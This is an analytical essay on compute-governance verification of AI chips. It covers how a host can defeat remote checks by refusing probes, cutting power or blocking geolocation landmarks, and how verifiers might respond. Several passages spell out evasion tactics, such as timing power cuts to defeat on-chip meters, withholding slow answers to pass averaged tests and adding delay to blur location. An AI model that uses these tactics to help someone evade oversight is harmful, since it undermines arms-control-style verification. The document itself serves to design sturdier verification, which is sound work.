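Whether it matters that a host can refuse to answer depends on what the host wants the verifier to believe. A customer who pays for eight H200s wants to know that it is getting at least that much, so a cheating provider has to make its hardware look better than it is, which a probe makes difficult. When a government wants to enforce a limit on training, a cheating host wants its hardware to look weaker than it is, which is easy. An export regulator's case is somewhere in between. A probe can help check that the eight chips are still there, because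 that is a claim about a minimum, but it can't rule out other chips in the building.

Some probes require the verifier to know the machine's maximum speed in advance. Ivanov and colleagues assume that, in a server with several kinds of GPU, their checksum program runs on the fastest one. An operator with a faster GPU that the verifier didn't know about might run an altered program on it and still finish in time.

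Signal delays are asymmetric in the same way, because a host can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay call these delays one-sided evidence. Such evidence can support a claim, but its absence doesn't support the opposite claim. A passed capacity test is also one-sided evidence.

### Filling the memory

One family of protocols looks like an exception. They work like the memory-residency test, but the random data fill the device's whole memory. The device has to keep nearly all of the data to answer the verifier's questions in time. If M is the total memory and D is the amount of data it holds, then

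free memory ≤ M − D

A chip with 80 GB of memory that holds 78 GB of random data has at most 2 GB left, too little to train a large model. The verifier seems to have established this limit with software alone.

But the probe shows only that the device stores at least D, which is another minimum. The verifier has to get M from somewhere else. If the operator has a second 80 GB chip that it never declared, 82 GB are free and the answers are the same as before.

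The operator could also have another machine hold the data and answer the questions while the chip works on something else. The nearest such machine is the server itself, which has its own processor and memory. In Monfared and colleagues' residency test, an answer is late if the GPU has to fetch the data from the server's memory. But if the server's processor could do the whole calculation, the data wouldn't have to travel. The verifier therefore needs a calculation that a GPU performs much faster than an ordinary processor, such as a large matrix multiplication. Even then, the verifier must rule out a spare GPU nearby.

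The operator can also exploit predictable timing. If the connection to the server's memory carries 50 GB per second, the operator can move 78 GB out of the chip in about 1.6 seconds and bring it back in the same time. With questions exactly one minute apart, it could use the freed chip memory for almost 57 seconds of every minute. Unpredictable questions with a short deadline would prevent this.

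The verifier also has to leave enough capacity for the declared chatbot, and the operator can use that capacity to run a different program. In theory, obfuscation could tie the capacity to one approved program by disguising that program so thoroughly that the host can't use its intermediate results, but the known general methods are far too slow for AI models.

A program can still use full memory by borrowing it as scratch space and restoring the original contents at the end, which theorists call catalytic computation. This probably wouldn't help much with training, but it makes the claim that "nothing else fits" slightly too strong.

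So the limit holds if the verifier knows the machine's total memory and can rule out outside help, but only while the operator keeps answering. If the operator stops, all the memory is immediately free for other uses.

### Would a key in the chip solve the problem?

A signature shows which chip produced a message, but the regulator can check a signed report only if the operator allows it to be sent.

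Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) seal off a virtual machine, a computer that exists only in software, from the host's software. Intel states in its white paper on TDX that protecting this machine against denial of service by the host is "not a security objective". In a separate specification for the operating system inside the sealed machine, Intel explains that the host's software fully controls the machine's resources. Google gives essentially the same reason in its security review of TDX 1.5. The host keeps this control by design, because a cloud company needs to be able to shut down a sealed machine when the customer has stopped paying.

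On AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, the host also creates and destroys the sealed machines. NVIDIA doesn't discuss denial of service in its overview of its attestation tools, so the overview doesn't show that NVIDIA formally excludes it. But an NVIDIA GPU receives its power and commands from the host, which is why Ivanov and colleagues left refusal out of SAGE's scope.

A stolen attestation key would be worse than a host that refuses to answer. In 2025, the TEE.fail researchers extracted these keys from servers they had physical access to. Anyone with such a key can forge reports that a verifier can't tell from real ones. The verifier then loses safety as well as liveness, because it may accept false claims. SAGE has the same weakness, because outsiders rely on attestation to know that its Intel enclave is real.

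How far a signed report can be trusted depends on who the suspect is. A company that owns its servers and worries about remote hackers can still learn a lot from one. In Malaysia the suspect owns the building and can open the server at any time. Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have broken NVIDIA's confidential computing at low cost. They also report that NVIDIA's protection doesn't cover advanced physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Intel says TDX protects against some physical attacks, such as capturing or altering the contents of memory, but not against those that put old memory contents back.

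Such attacks are cheap enough for a dishonest reseller to carry out, as well as a state. In April 2026 Ansari argued that hardware for governing AI should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible. He compared this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states keep to their nuclear commitments. Tamper-evident hardware is useful only if somebody can inspect it in person, so the verifier again cannot rely on software alone.

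A meter inside the chip could help establish the missing maximum, which no puzzle can provide, if its signing key remains secret. The meter would count every operation, keep its total when the power is off and sign the total on request. If the server goes silent in March and answers again in April, the difference between the two readings shows how much that chip did between the two valid answers. However, the meter doesn't count other chips' operations, and the operator can withhold the April reading forever.

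The counters already on GPUs can't serve as such a meter, because a privileged host can tamper with them. Ansari describes a purpose-built design by Petrie, with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks would also enforce a usage allowance, so a chip without a valid licence would stop working. The host could still refuse to answer, but it would eventually lose the use of the chip. According to Ansari, no working prototype of such on-chip meters exists.

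## What is lost when the host cuts the power?

Unlike the host's other two options, cutting the power interrupts the server's work. A server can refuse a probe or fail to reach a landmark and keep running, but when it loses power it stops, loses most of what was in its memory and has to start again. Honest hosts also have power cuts, so a dishonest host can plausibly claim that a deliberate one was an accident.

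### From the cut to the restart

Suppose the regulator checks the server in Malaysia every ten minutes. A valid answer arrives at 02:00, the power goes off at 02:05 and returns at 05:30, and the next valid answer arrives at 05:50. The outage lasted 3 hours 25 minutes, but the gap between the two valid answers lasted 3 hours 50 minutes, because the regulator also has no evidence for the five minutes before the outage or the 20 minutes after it.

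Any probe running at 02:05 ends without a result. Working memory holds data only while it has power, so the server and its GPUs lose the chatbot's model, the random data of a memory-residency test, and any temporary keys. These include the GPU's copy of the key it shared with SAGE's verifier, and the verifier's own copy is useless without it. A signing key that the chipmaker built into the silicon survives, but the chip and the verifier have to open a new session before they can use it.

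At 05:30 the server starts from its first instruction. Dave, Wiseman and Safford (2021), in *SEDAT*, describe this process for servers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Before each piece of firmware runs, the system hashes it and adds the hash to a register in the TPM:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece)

The bootloader and the operating system are then recorded in the same way. Each value depends on the previous one, so nobody can later remove a piece from the record or change the order. The TPM signs the final values together with a nonce from the verifier. Under the TPM 2.0 standard, the signed report also includes a count of restarts, so the operator can't claim that the server ran all night if it restarted.

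The regulator now knows which firmware and operating system the server loaded at 05:30. The registers reset to their starting values when the power returned, and they contain no trace of what anyone did to the server while it was off.

The regulator also has to rebuild any software-based root of trust. With SAGE, that means running the checksum again, but the regulator can no longer assume it knows the GPU's model and clock speed, because somebody may have replaced the cards.

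### What the gap costs

If the 02:00 answer showed that an enrolled H200 was present and running the approved program, a later power cut doesn't change that. The regulator may also be able to recognise the same chip at 05:50 by its fingerprint, provided the fingerprint survives a restart. Neither Alpay and Alpay nor Tee and Happel have shown that it does.

The regulator loses its continuous view of the machine. During the 3 hours 50 minutes without power, the operator could have changed the firmware, copied the disks, fitted a listening device to the memory or carried the GPUs to another building. Fingerprinting the chips wouldn't reveal any of this. A chip has the same fingerprint whether it spent three hours training a model in somebody else's server or lay switched off in its rack.

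The regulator can at least put an upper limit on the hidden use. Eight chips can't do more than eight chips' work, so a gap of 3 hours 50 minutes hides at most

8 × 3.83 ≈ 31 chip-hours

In Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, the regulator would count the chip-hours in these gaps as unverified. A single gap is a small part of the 5,760 chip-hours in a month, but one every night would add up to about 920, or 16%. The regulator would be right to treat that as a problem even if every outage had an innocent cause.

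No such limit applies to tampering. If the operator copies the chip's signing key during the gap, any later evidence that depends on the key is unreliable.

### Between two checks

A server that never loses power also has gaps, because a check covers only a moment. The verifier establishes a fact and relies on it later, but the fact may have changed in between. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

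*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies how small devices, such as electricity meters, can pass a software check after running a different program. For example, someone could reprogram a meter to report false readings, then restore the original program just before the check at the end of the billing period. The meter would pass the check even though the bill was wrong. Surprise checks may not help, because the request arrives over a network, and malware that detects it can delete itself before the check begins.

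Their remedy is a small circuit that records when the program memory last changed. The device includes this time in its authenticated answer, so the verifier learns how long the program has been in place. The circuit wouldn't transfer easily to the server in Malaysia. It needs extra hardware in the chip, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon designed it for devices with about 64 kilobytes of memory, whose program rarely changes. An operator legitimately loads new programs and data onto a GPU all day, so the regulator would learn very little from the time of the last change.

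More frequent checks shorten the intervals between them but don't remove them. Alpay and Alpay's sweep of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so a verifier that ran one every minute would cover about 4% of the time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon considered having a device check itself continually, but concluded that this could leave too little computing time for its real work.

Random timing makes better use of the same number of checks. If checks come at random with an average interval T, a violation that lasts for a time v escapes all of them with probability

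P = e^(−v/T)

If requests arrive ten minutes apart on average, five minutes of forbidden use goes undetected 61% of the time, and an hour only about 0.25% of the time. These figures hold only if the host can't clean up between receiving a request and answering it, so the deadline must be too short for a training run to save its progress and clear the chip.

### A counter that the host can interrupt

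An on-chip meter like the one described in the previous section would cover the intervals. But the meter has to save its total to memory that keeps its contents without power, and the host decides when the power goes off.

Some early smart cards locked after a few wrong PINs, but an attacker could get around the limit by cutting the power. The card kept the number of failures in permanent memory and recorded each failure only after comparing the PIN. Writing to that memory changed the card's power consumption, so an attacker could watch the current and cut the power after a wrong guess, before the card had recorded it. By repeating this, the attacker could try every possible PIN. Designers responded by making the card record a failed attempt before comparing the PIN, then clear the record if the PIN was right.

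A meter on a GPU could fail in the same way. Suppose it saves its total once an hour and a restart takes five minutes. The operator repeatedly saves the training run's progress, cuts the power after 59 minutes and restarts. The chip works for 59 of every 64 minutes, but the meter's saved total never increases.

The smart-card remedy works here too. The meter records an hour of use before the hour begins, and the chip starts work only after the write has finished. A power cut can then make the total too high but never too low. That suits a regulator who enforces a maximum, but if an honest operator has an unreliable power supply, the meter will count work the chips never did. Permanent memory also wears out. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, puts the life of such memory in the TPMs of 2011 at about 100,000 writes. It would last more than eleven years at one write an hour, but 69 days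 at one a minute.

A running total is small enough to stay inside the chip, but a log of which programs ran, and when, is probably too large, so the chip would have to store it on the server's disk, which the host controls. Encryption and signatures stop the host from reading or editing the log, but the host can still replace it with last month's copy, which also has a valid signature. This is called a rollback attack, and it can also undo a password change or bring back a security hole that an update had closed.

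A counter in the chip that only goes up can stop the host from restoring an old log, but an honest operator could then lose an expensive chip to one badly timed power failure. The chip adds 1 to the counter at every change, stores the new number in the log, and after a restart accepts only a log whose number matches. If the power fails after the counter has gone up but before the new log reaches the disk, no matching log exists, and the chip will reject every log from then on. If the chip instead lets the host go back one step after a crash, a dishonest host can undo the latest change at any time by causing a crash.

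Protection against both problems is called state continuity: after any interruption, a program must resume from where it stopped, and not from an earlier or invented state. In Memoir, trusted memory holds a short summary h of all the requests that the program has ever received:

h_new = H(h_old ‖ request)

The host saves each request to disk before the program handles it. If the power fails halfway, the host gives the program the old state and the last request again. The program combines the two, checks the result against the summary in trusted memory and repeats the step if they match. A different request would produce a different summary, which the program would reject. Parno and colleagues require the program to be deterministic, so the repeated step has the same outcome and the host gains nothing by cutting the power.

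Memoir assumes an attacker who controls the power and the disk, as the operator in Malaysia does. But it also assumes that the attacker can't carry out sophisticated hardware attacks, such as physically reading memory, and the operator might. Memoir also has a faster version that needs only two writes to permanent memory each time the machine starts. That version can't cope with an unexpected power failure, so it requires a backup power supply, which would belong to the operator.

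Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) argue in *ROTE* that a single machine can't prevent rollback efficiently, so they have several processors help each other. This works well for a company that fears an attack on one of its servers. But if all the processors are in the operator's building, the operator can switch them off together, so the regulator would want at least some of them elsewhere.

State continuity can't keep a machine running. Strackx and Piessens's *Ariadne* requires a program either to recover its last stored state or to stop when it detects tampering. Parno and colleagues exclude denial of service because an attacker "could always choose to turn off the computer". A log with state continuity would be accurate up to the power cut and would continue correctly after the restart, but it couldn't record anything done to the chip while the power was off.

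### Noticing that a machine was away

The verifier can still record that the machine was off and for how long, which is useful if tampering takes time. To read a key from a chip, an attacker may have to open the packaging and place fine probes on the wiring, and the device has to be off for at least part of that work. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues estimate in *DARPA: Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks* (2016) that such attacks take from several hours to weeks. Their protocol is unrelated to the US defence agency of the same name.

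The protocol is for networks of small devices that nobody watches, for example on a factory floor. At regular intervals, every device sends the others a heartbeat, a short signed message with the current time, and records the heartbeats it receives. The verifier collects the records later. An attacker who has extracted a device's key can sign the missing heartbeats afterwards, but by then the other devices have already recorded the absence. If t_hb is the interval between heartbeats, δ the largest difference between two clocks and t_tx the longest time a message takes, the protocol requires

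T_cap > t_hb + 2δ + t_tx

where T_cap is the least time that tampering takes. The right-hand side is the longest absence that can go unnoticed. The clocks have to be ones that software can't change. Otherwise, malware on the other devices could turn them back and make a late heartbeat look punctual.

A complete record of heartbeats shows that no device was away long enough for tampering, as long as the assumption about T_cap holds. A missing heartbeat doesn't prove tampering, because the message may just have been lost. Ibrahim and colleagues accept such false alarms to avoid missing an attack.

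Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017), in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, consider that drawback too serious. In the DARPA protocol, one lost heartbeat can put the whole network under suspicion. The number of messages also grows with the square of the number of devices, so 10,000 devices would send about 100 million messages per interval. In their own protocol, one device issues a new secret in each interval, and the others need the previous secret to get it, so the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of devices. But a device that is away for a whole interval, even because of an innocent outage, misses a secret and can't get any later one.

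*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for checking groups of devices and identifies three ways of detecting physical attacks: heartbeats, regularly changed secrets and frequent full checks. All three assume that the attacker has to take the device offline for some minimum time. Some protocols count a device that doesn't answer as compromised, while others, such as *PADS* (2018), list it as "unknown", a choice discussed in the next section.

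An example with invented numbers shows what absence detection would involve for data centres. Suppose tampering takes two hours, heartbeats come every ten minutes, and three misses in a row raise an alarm. The third miss comes 20 to 30 minutes after the power goes off, so the verifier still has at least an hour and a half before the tampering could be complete. Now suppose the verifier monitors 10,000 machines, each of which has one innocent outage a year that is long enough to raise an alarm:

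10,000 / 365 ≈ 27 false alarms a day

If hosts tampered with ten of these machines a year, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Inspectors who had found nothing a few hundred times in a row might search less carefully.

If the verifier waited for eleven misses, the alarm would come 100 to 110 minutes after the cut, still within the two hours. If only a tenth of innocent outages last that long, there would be fewer than three false alarms a day. But the verifier might have only ten minutes to react, and the alarm would come too late if a skilled team could do the job in 90 minutes.

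Outages also come in clusters, which the average of 27 a day doesn't show. When a storm cuts the power to a data centre, every machine in it goes silent at once. The verifier may get several thousand alarms in one night, all with the same believable explanation, which gives an operator a good opportunity to work on one server undisturbed.

### When the minimum time is no protection

Side-channel attacks, such as reading a key from a chip's power use, don't require the device to be off. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude these attacks, which they say can take from a few minutes to a day. They expect somebody to notice the bulky equipment. But if the attacker owns the data centre, anyone who noticed it would have no reason to object.

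The minimum time applies to tampering, not to removal. Unplugging a server and moving it to the building next door might take a quarter of an hour. An alarm requires three missed heartbeats, so an absence of less than 20 minutes never raises one. The heartbeats can then continue from the new address, showing that the chip still works but not that it is still in the licensed building. The operator may also be able to split up a longer job. Two hours of work fits into seven absences of less than 20 minutes each, if the work can be interrupted. Opening a chip probably can't be done in stages, but fitting extra hardware to a server might be.

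DARPA needs at least one device that the attacker hasn't captured, so that it can record the absence. The operator in Malaysia has physical access to every machine in the building, so the regulator would have to receive the heartbeats on its own server. The heartbeats would then travel over the internet, and every network failure would also look like an absence.

A single long outage that the regulator excuses may be enough to defeat the system. If the operator uses the outage to copy the signing key, another machine can send perfect heartbeats from then on while the H200s work elsewhere.

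The regulator could avoid this by using fingerprints as heartbeats, since a fingerprint involves no key the operator could copy. But each heartbeat would use up one of the seeds enrolled in advance. With Tee and Happel's method and a heartbeat every ten minutes, each chip would need about two weeks of enrolment for every year of monitoring.

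## What is lost when the host refuses to run the probe?

A host that refuses a probe can continue any hidden work. The verifier doesn't get the answer to that probe, and it may also draw the wrong conclusion from the answers it does get.

The operator in Malaysia could refuse every request, answer most requests but refuse when it chooses, or run the probe many times and submit only the results that look good.

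Total refusal is the easiest of these cases to handle, because nobody could mistake a missing answer for compliance. The regulator keeps the evidence it already had and treats everything after the last valid answer as unverified.

Refusing at chosen times is worse for a careless verifier. Suppose the regulator sends a request every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The operator trains a forbidden model from 22:00 to 06:00, ignores the 48 requests that arrive during those hours, and passes the other 96. A summary that lists only the results received shows 96 passes out of 96, although a third of the chip-hours are unverified.

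Submitting only the good results works when results vary from run to run. If a machine that ought to fail passes a noisy test 5% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Alpay and Alpay treat missing multiprocessors, a poor match with the first map or a steady drift as signs of a failed measurement, so damage within a run should be visible. But their certificate doesn't record how many runs the operator attempted. If the operator discards 19 bad runs and hashes the twentieth, the certificate looks the same as one from a single honest attempt.

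To counter both tricks, the verifier numbers every request and records it on its own server before sending it, so that each one ends up with either a result or a blank. The verifier should also count repeats. SAGE's verifier starts again after a slow run because an honest run is too slow about 0.5% of the time. If runs are independent, an honest machine would be too slow three times in a row only once in eight million attempts, so a verifier that allows restarts without counting them discards good evidence that the machine is not honest.

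### An average that skips the missing rounds

The minimum-rate test by Monfared and colleagues shows how easily a calculation can hide missing answers. In each round of their Algorithm 1, the verifier sends fresh puzzles and starts a timer. If a valid answer arrives, the verifier adds the time taken to a total, S, and adds 1 to a count, R. At the end it computes

average time = S / R

and accepts the machine if this is within the limit of 1/λ_min.

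R counts only the rounds that the machine completed, not all the rounds that the verifier started. A wrong answer drops out of the average, and Algorithm 1 has no step for an answer that never comes. The accompanying text says that the GPU must return a solution within a prescribed time, but the algorithm doesn't include this requirement.

Suppose a round takes 1.0 second when the GPU is otherwise idle and 2.5 seconds when it is busy with undeclared work. The limit is 1.5 seconds, and the GPU is busy in 40% of rounds.

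| What happens in the busy rounds | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The host answers them | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6 s | Fail |
| The host stays silent and the verifier skips them | 1.0 s | Pass |
| The host stays silent and the verifier counts each as 10 s | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 s | Fail |

The host passes by leaving out exactly the rounds that would have exposed it.

With the hash search, a host could pass even if its GPU were busy all the time. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. If the average on a busy GPU is 2.5 seconds, the host can send only the answers it finds within 2.5 seconds and drop the rest. It then answers 63% of rounds, in about 1.05 seconds on average, and passes comfortably.

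Counting each missing round as 10 seconds removes the host's incentive to stay silent, provided that answering would have taken less than 10 seconds. The size of the penalty also determines how many innocent failures the test allows. In the example, an idle GPU can miss up to 5.6% of rounds before its average exceeds 1.5 seconds. The test still isn't strict, because a host that answers every round can keep its GPU busy in a third of them and average exactly 1.5 seconds.

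In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues describe another possible repair, which fixes the length of the test instead of the number of answers. The verifier counts the solutions that arrive within a set time and accepts the machine if there are enough of them. Every withheld answer lowers the count. The host also gains nothing by abandoning an unlucky search, because the expected remaining time to a solution doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted.

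The number of solutions required to pass has to allow for bad luck. If a GPU working at the minimum rate finds 20 solutions on average, and the verifier accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the pass mark is 13. On average, the GPU would reach 13 about 65% of the way through the test and could do something else for the remaining 35%. With a test ten times as long, the pass mark is about 177 out of an expected 200, and the spare time shrinks to roughly 12%. A GPU faster than the minimum has more time to spare in both cases.

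Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage" and say that designing a protocol is not their goal, so it would be unfair to fault Algorithm 1 for lacking a rule for missing answers. But anyone who builds a certificate on the algorithm has to add one.

### Twenty silent machines out of 200

Missing answers also distort estimates for a whole fleet. Suppose a regulator picks 200 machines at random from 10,000, and 180 pass while 20 don't answer. For simplicity, assume that a machine in violation never passes.

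If a share p of all machines is in violation, the chance that 180 randomly chosen machines include no violator is (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.7%

The regulator might therefore report, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 170 of the 10,000 machines are in violation.

This calculation treats the 180 machines that answered as a random sample of the fleet, which is valid only if violating machines are no more likely to go unanswered than compliant ones. But an operator who expects a machine to fail the probe has an obvious reason not to run it. Without the assumption, all 20 machines that didn't answer could be in violation, which is 10% of the 200 sampled. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% upper bound for the whole fleet is then about 14%, or 1,400 machines.

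The 10% is a worst case, not an estimate, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it if the same share of machines stayed silent. If the regulator tested 2,000 machines and 200 stayed silent, the worst case would still be 10% of the sample. Replacing the 20 silent machines with 20 that answer would also be a mistake, because the record would then show 200 passes out of 200 and a bound of 1.5%, although the regulator had learned nothing about the machines that refused.

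Information about the silent machines themselves would help. If inspectors visited ten of the 20, chosen at random, and established that all ten were compliant, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that at most three of the 20 were violators. The worst-case violation rate for the sample would fall from 10% to 1.5%.

### Why an honest host might refuse

An operator may miss a check because it is replacing a faulty GPU or updating a driver. It may also be short of capacity. The continuous puzzles use the same chip as the chatbot, so at a busy hour the operator might rather miss a check than make paying customers wait.

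Confidentiality is a more lasting reason to refuse. Monfared and colleagues warn that solving times could reveal rough patterns in the other work on a GPU. They suggest that padding, random delays or added noise might prevent this, but these could also blur the timings that the verifier needs. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. They describe a trade-off between transparency and security, since a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less safe.

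A company's security policy may also forbid outsiders' code on its servers, and this may be a genuine reason to refuse the probe. One of Alpay and Alpay's measurements also records how work on one part of a chip can interfere with work on another, which they consider relevant to security when several customers share a GPU.

A dishonest operator can give any of these reasons, so the verifier has to judge how strongly a refusal indicates guilt. Courts face a similar question when a party withholds evidence. They sometimes draw an adverse inference, meaning they assume the evidence would have harmed that party.

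The strength of that inference depends on how often honest hosts refuse. Suppose 100 of 10,000 machines are in violation, and hosts refuse the check on 90% of those machines and 5% of the rest. There would be 90 refusals from violators and 495 from honest hosts, so only 15% of refusals would come from violators. If honest hosts refused just 0.5% of the time, that share would rise to about 65%. A verifier can therefore make a refusal more informative by making it easier for honest hosts to comply, for example with short probes, agreed maintenance times and tests that reveal little about the host's other work.

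### Should silence count against the host?

A verifier can ignore a missed answer, count it as a failure, allow a fixed number of them, or send inspectors. Researchers study such choices with inspection games, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who might gain by breaking the rules.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple model for arms control. An undetected violation brings a gain d, a detected one brings a penalty b, and β is the probability that a violation goes undetected. Obeying the rules brings zero. A violation therefore doesn't pay if

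dβ − b(1 − β) < 0, or β < b/(b + d)

If the penalty is four times the gain, β has to be below 80%, so the verifier must detect more than 20% of violations.

A verifier that ignores silence never accuses a host over a broken cable. Ignoring silence doesn't weaken a claim such as "these eight chips were in the server on 3 March", which needs only one good answer. But if the claim covers a whole month, the host can refuse every probe that would expose a violation. If the verifier has no other evidence, β is then 1, and no penalty is large enough to deter the host.

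An operator can't escape a check by refusing to run it if silence counts as failure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to set this up in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier could presume that a party that won't cooperate has broken the underlying rule, which they say is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. Under the second approach, the regulator could accuse the operator in Malaysia of missing an answer, which is a much smaller step than accusing it of training a forbidden model, and wouldn't have to guess at its reasons.

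Honest hosts also miss answers, so treating a missed answer as a violation can cause false alarms. In Avenhaus's model, false alarms make obedience less attractive, because a host that may be penalized even when it obeys has less to lose by cheating. Suppose a host gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 4 from a detected one, and loses 3 from a false alarm, which an honest host faces 10% of the time. An honest host then loses 0.3 on average, so the verifier has to detect more than 26% of violations to deter cheating, instead of 20% without false alarms.

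False alarms also tempt the verifier to stop checking. If it expects everyone to comply, it expects checks to produce only false alarms, but if it stops, hosts have a reason to cheat again. Avenhaus shows that the verifier can avoid this problem by committing to a rule and announcing it credibly in advance. With a suitable false-alarm rate, legal behaviour becomes the host's equilibrium strategy. A regulator should therefore publish its rule for missing answers before any occur, and apply it even when the host's excuse sounds good.

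A verifier can also respond to missing evidence without accusing anyone. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), operators must power off AI hardware if the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance about how it is used. Inspectors or another approved method must then continuously confirm that it stays off. The shutdown prevents hidden work on the hardware whatever the reason for the missing evidence, but an honest operator loses business while the hardware is off.

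Allowing a quota of missed answers leaves hosts time for maintenance. With a check every ten minutes, a 5% quota would excuse 216 of the 4,320 checks in a 30-day month, or 36 hours. That is 288 chip-hours a month on eight chips and 360,000 on 10,000 chips. A dishonest operator would use all 36 hours, though an honest one might need only ten for maintenance.

The host also sees each request before deciding whether to refuse, so it can refuse only those it would fail. Limiting consecutive misses helps little if a training run can save its progress and resume later. A better rule would excuse only maintenance that the operator announces before a request arrives. The operator could still lie about the maintenance, but it would have to plan the lie, and the verifier would know when to send an inspector.

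Sending inspectors lets the verifier investigate a host's silence before judging it. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or organisation more closely, and if necessary use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the host switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. They note that the burden of an investigation also gives hosts a reason to avoid ambiguity. To deter a host from spreading a large violation over many small doubtful incidents, they suggest imposing a partial penalty for each incident, or a full penalty with some probability.

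Inspections need no new technology, and Ansari rates them as deployable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The verifier doesn't have to investigate every silence, however. Avenhaus calculates how often a transport company should check tickets. A passenger gains nothing by dodging the fare once the chance of a check reaches the fare divided by the fine. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour in one estimate, which makes the 288 chip-hours above worth $576. With a $10,000 penalty, inspecting about one silent host in 17 would remove the profit, if an inspection always exposed the hidden work. This may deter a company that wants free computing time, but a state that wants a forbidden model would value those hours very differently.

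The verifier may also run out of inspections. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, models an inspector who has m visits to spread over n periods, while the other side counts the visits. If the host plans one violation and the penalty equals the reward, its expected gain is

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

times the reward, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. With three visits in twelve months, the gain is 165/299, or about 55% of the reward. With six visits it is 18%. If the inspector commits to the random schedule in advance, the host obeys the rules for as long as visits remain. Once it has seen the last one, nothing deters it.

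In von Stengel's model the inspector decides when to use a visit, but if every refused probe triggers one, the host controls the timing. It could refuse a few probes while doing nothing wrong, wait until the inspector has used up the visits, and then start the forbidden work. The inspector would do better to visit a random share of the hosts that refuse and keep some visits for hosts that have answered every probe.

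Von Stengel also assumes that an inspection catches any violation committed in the same period. But inspectors who respond to a silence arrive after it begins, perhaps days later. They can count the chips and check for tampering, but by then the operator may have deleted the training run and restarted the chatbot.

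## What is lost when the host blocks the services that locate the machine?

A host can leave the power on, run every GPU probe honestly and still stop the verifier from learning where the machine is. The location part of Alpay and Alpay's certificate depends on servers elsewhere on the internet. All traffic between them and the machine crosses the host's network, so the host can block it with one firewall rule while the chatbot keeps answering customers.

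### From delay to distance

A landmark sends the machine a message and measures the round-trip time ρ until the answer arrives. The signal has to cover the distance twice, and it can't travel faster than light. Whatever answered is therefore within a radius

r = ½ρκc

of the landmark. Here c is the speed of light in a vacuum, and κ is the fraction of it that a signal reaches in the cable, about 2/3 for glass fibre. That makes κc about 200 km per millisecond, so every millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the radius.

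When Alpay and Alpay located a rented B200, the fastest answer took 0.79 milliseconds:

r = ½ × 0.79 × 200 = 79 km

If the host had delayed every answer by 20 milliseconds, the landmark would have measured 20.79 milliseconds and the radius would have been about 2,079 km. The larger circle would still contain the machine, so the result would be correct but much less useful.

Suppose the regulator in the Malaysian example has a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and mainly wants to know that the H200s aren't in China. Hainan, China's southernmost island province, is roughly 1,900 km away, so any answer that arrives within 19 milliseconds rules it out. An artificial delay of 20 milliseconds is enough to keep any answer from arriving that quickly.

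The licence condition is stricter because it requires the chips to stay in one building, which signal delays can't establish. Alpay and Alpay claim a precision between a metropolitan area and a continent. If the building were in Johor Bahru, just across the strait from Singapore, a 79 km circle would cover all of Singapore and part of Indonesia.

Setting κ to 2/3 also assumes that signals travel through fibre. A microwave link sends them through the air at almost the speed of light, so if the operator might have one, the regulator should set κ to 1. The radius for 0.79 milliseconds then grows to about 118 km, and an answer must arrive within 12.7 milliseconds to rule out Hainan.

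### A rented machine in Sofia and a B200

Alpay and Alpay first tried the method on a rented machine whose claimed location was Sofia, Bulgaria. Of 48 landmarks, 30 produced a measurement. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which corresponds to a round trip of almost 32 milliseconds. It covers about 31 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Africa.

Alpay and Alpay then checked a list of false locations and rejected each one that lay outside at least one circle. New York was outside by 3,158 km and Sydney by 13,191 km. They report that the test rejected 9 of 11 false sites, but they list only 10. The test wrongly accepted one of those 10, Reykjavik.

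They used two other pieces of evidence to rule out Reykjavik. Cloudflare, a company with servers in many cities, handled the machine's traffic in Sofia, and the machine's internet address belonged to a Bulgarian provider. Both facts concern where the traffic joined the public internet. A host elsewhere could produce the same evidence by sending its traffic through a computer in Sofia.

In this first test, the rented machine seems to have timed the messages it sent to the landmarks, which weakens the result against a hostile host. The rule that a host can only lengthen a delay holds if the landmark does the timing. A host that controls the software beneath the tenant's program could give that program false times and make a distant landmark look close.

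The B200 test avoided this problem. Alpay and Alpay did the timing with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers. The B200's server didn't answer pings, the simplest kind of test message, so the devices tried to connect to an open port, a numbered point where a computer accepts connections, and timed the server's response.

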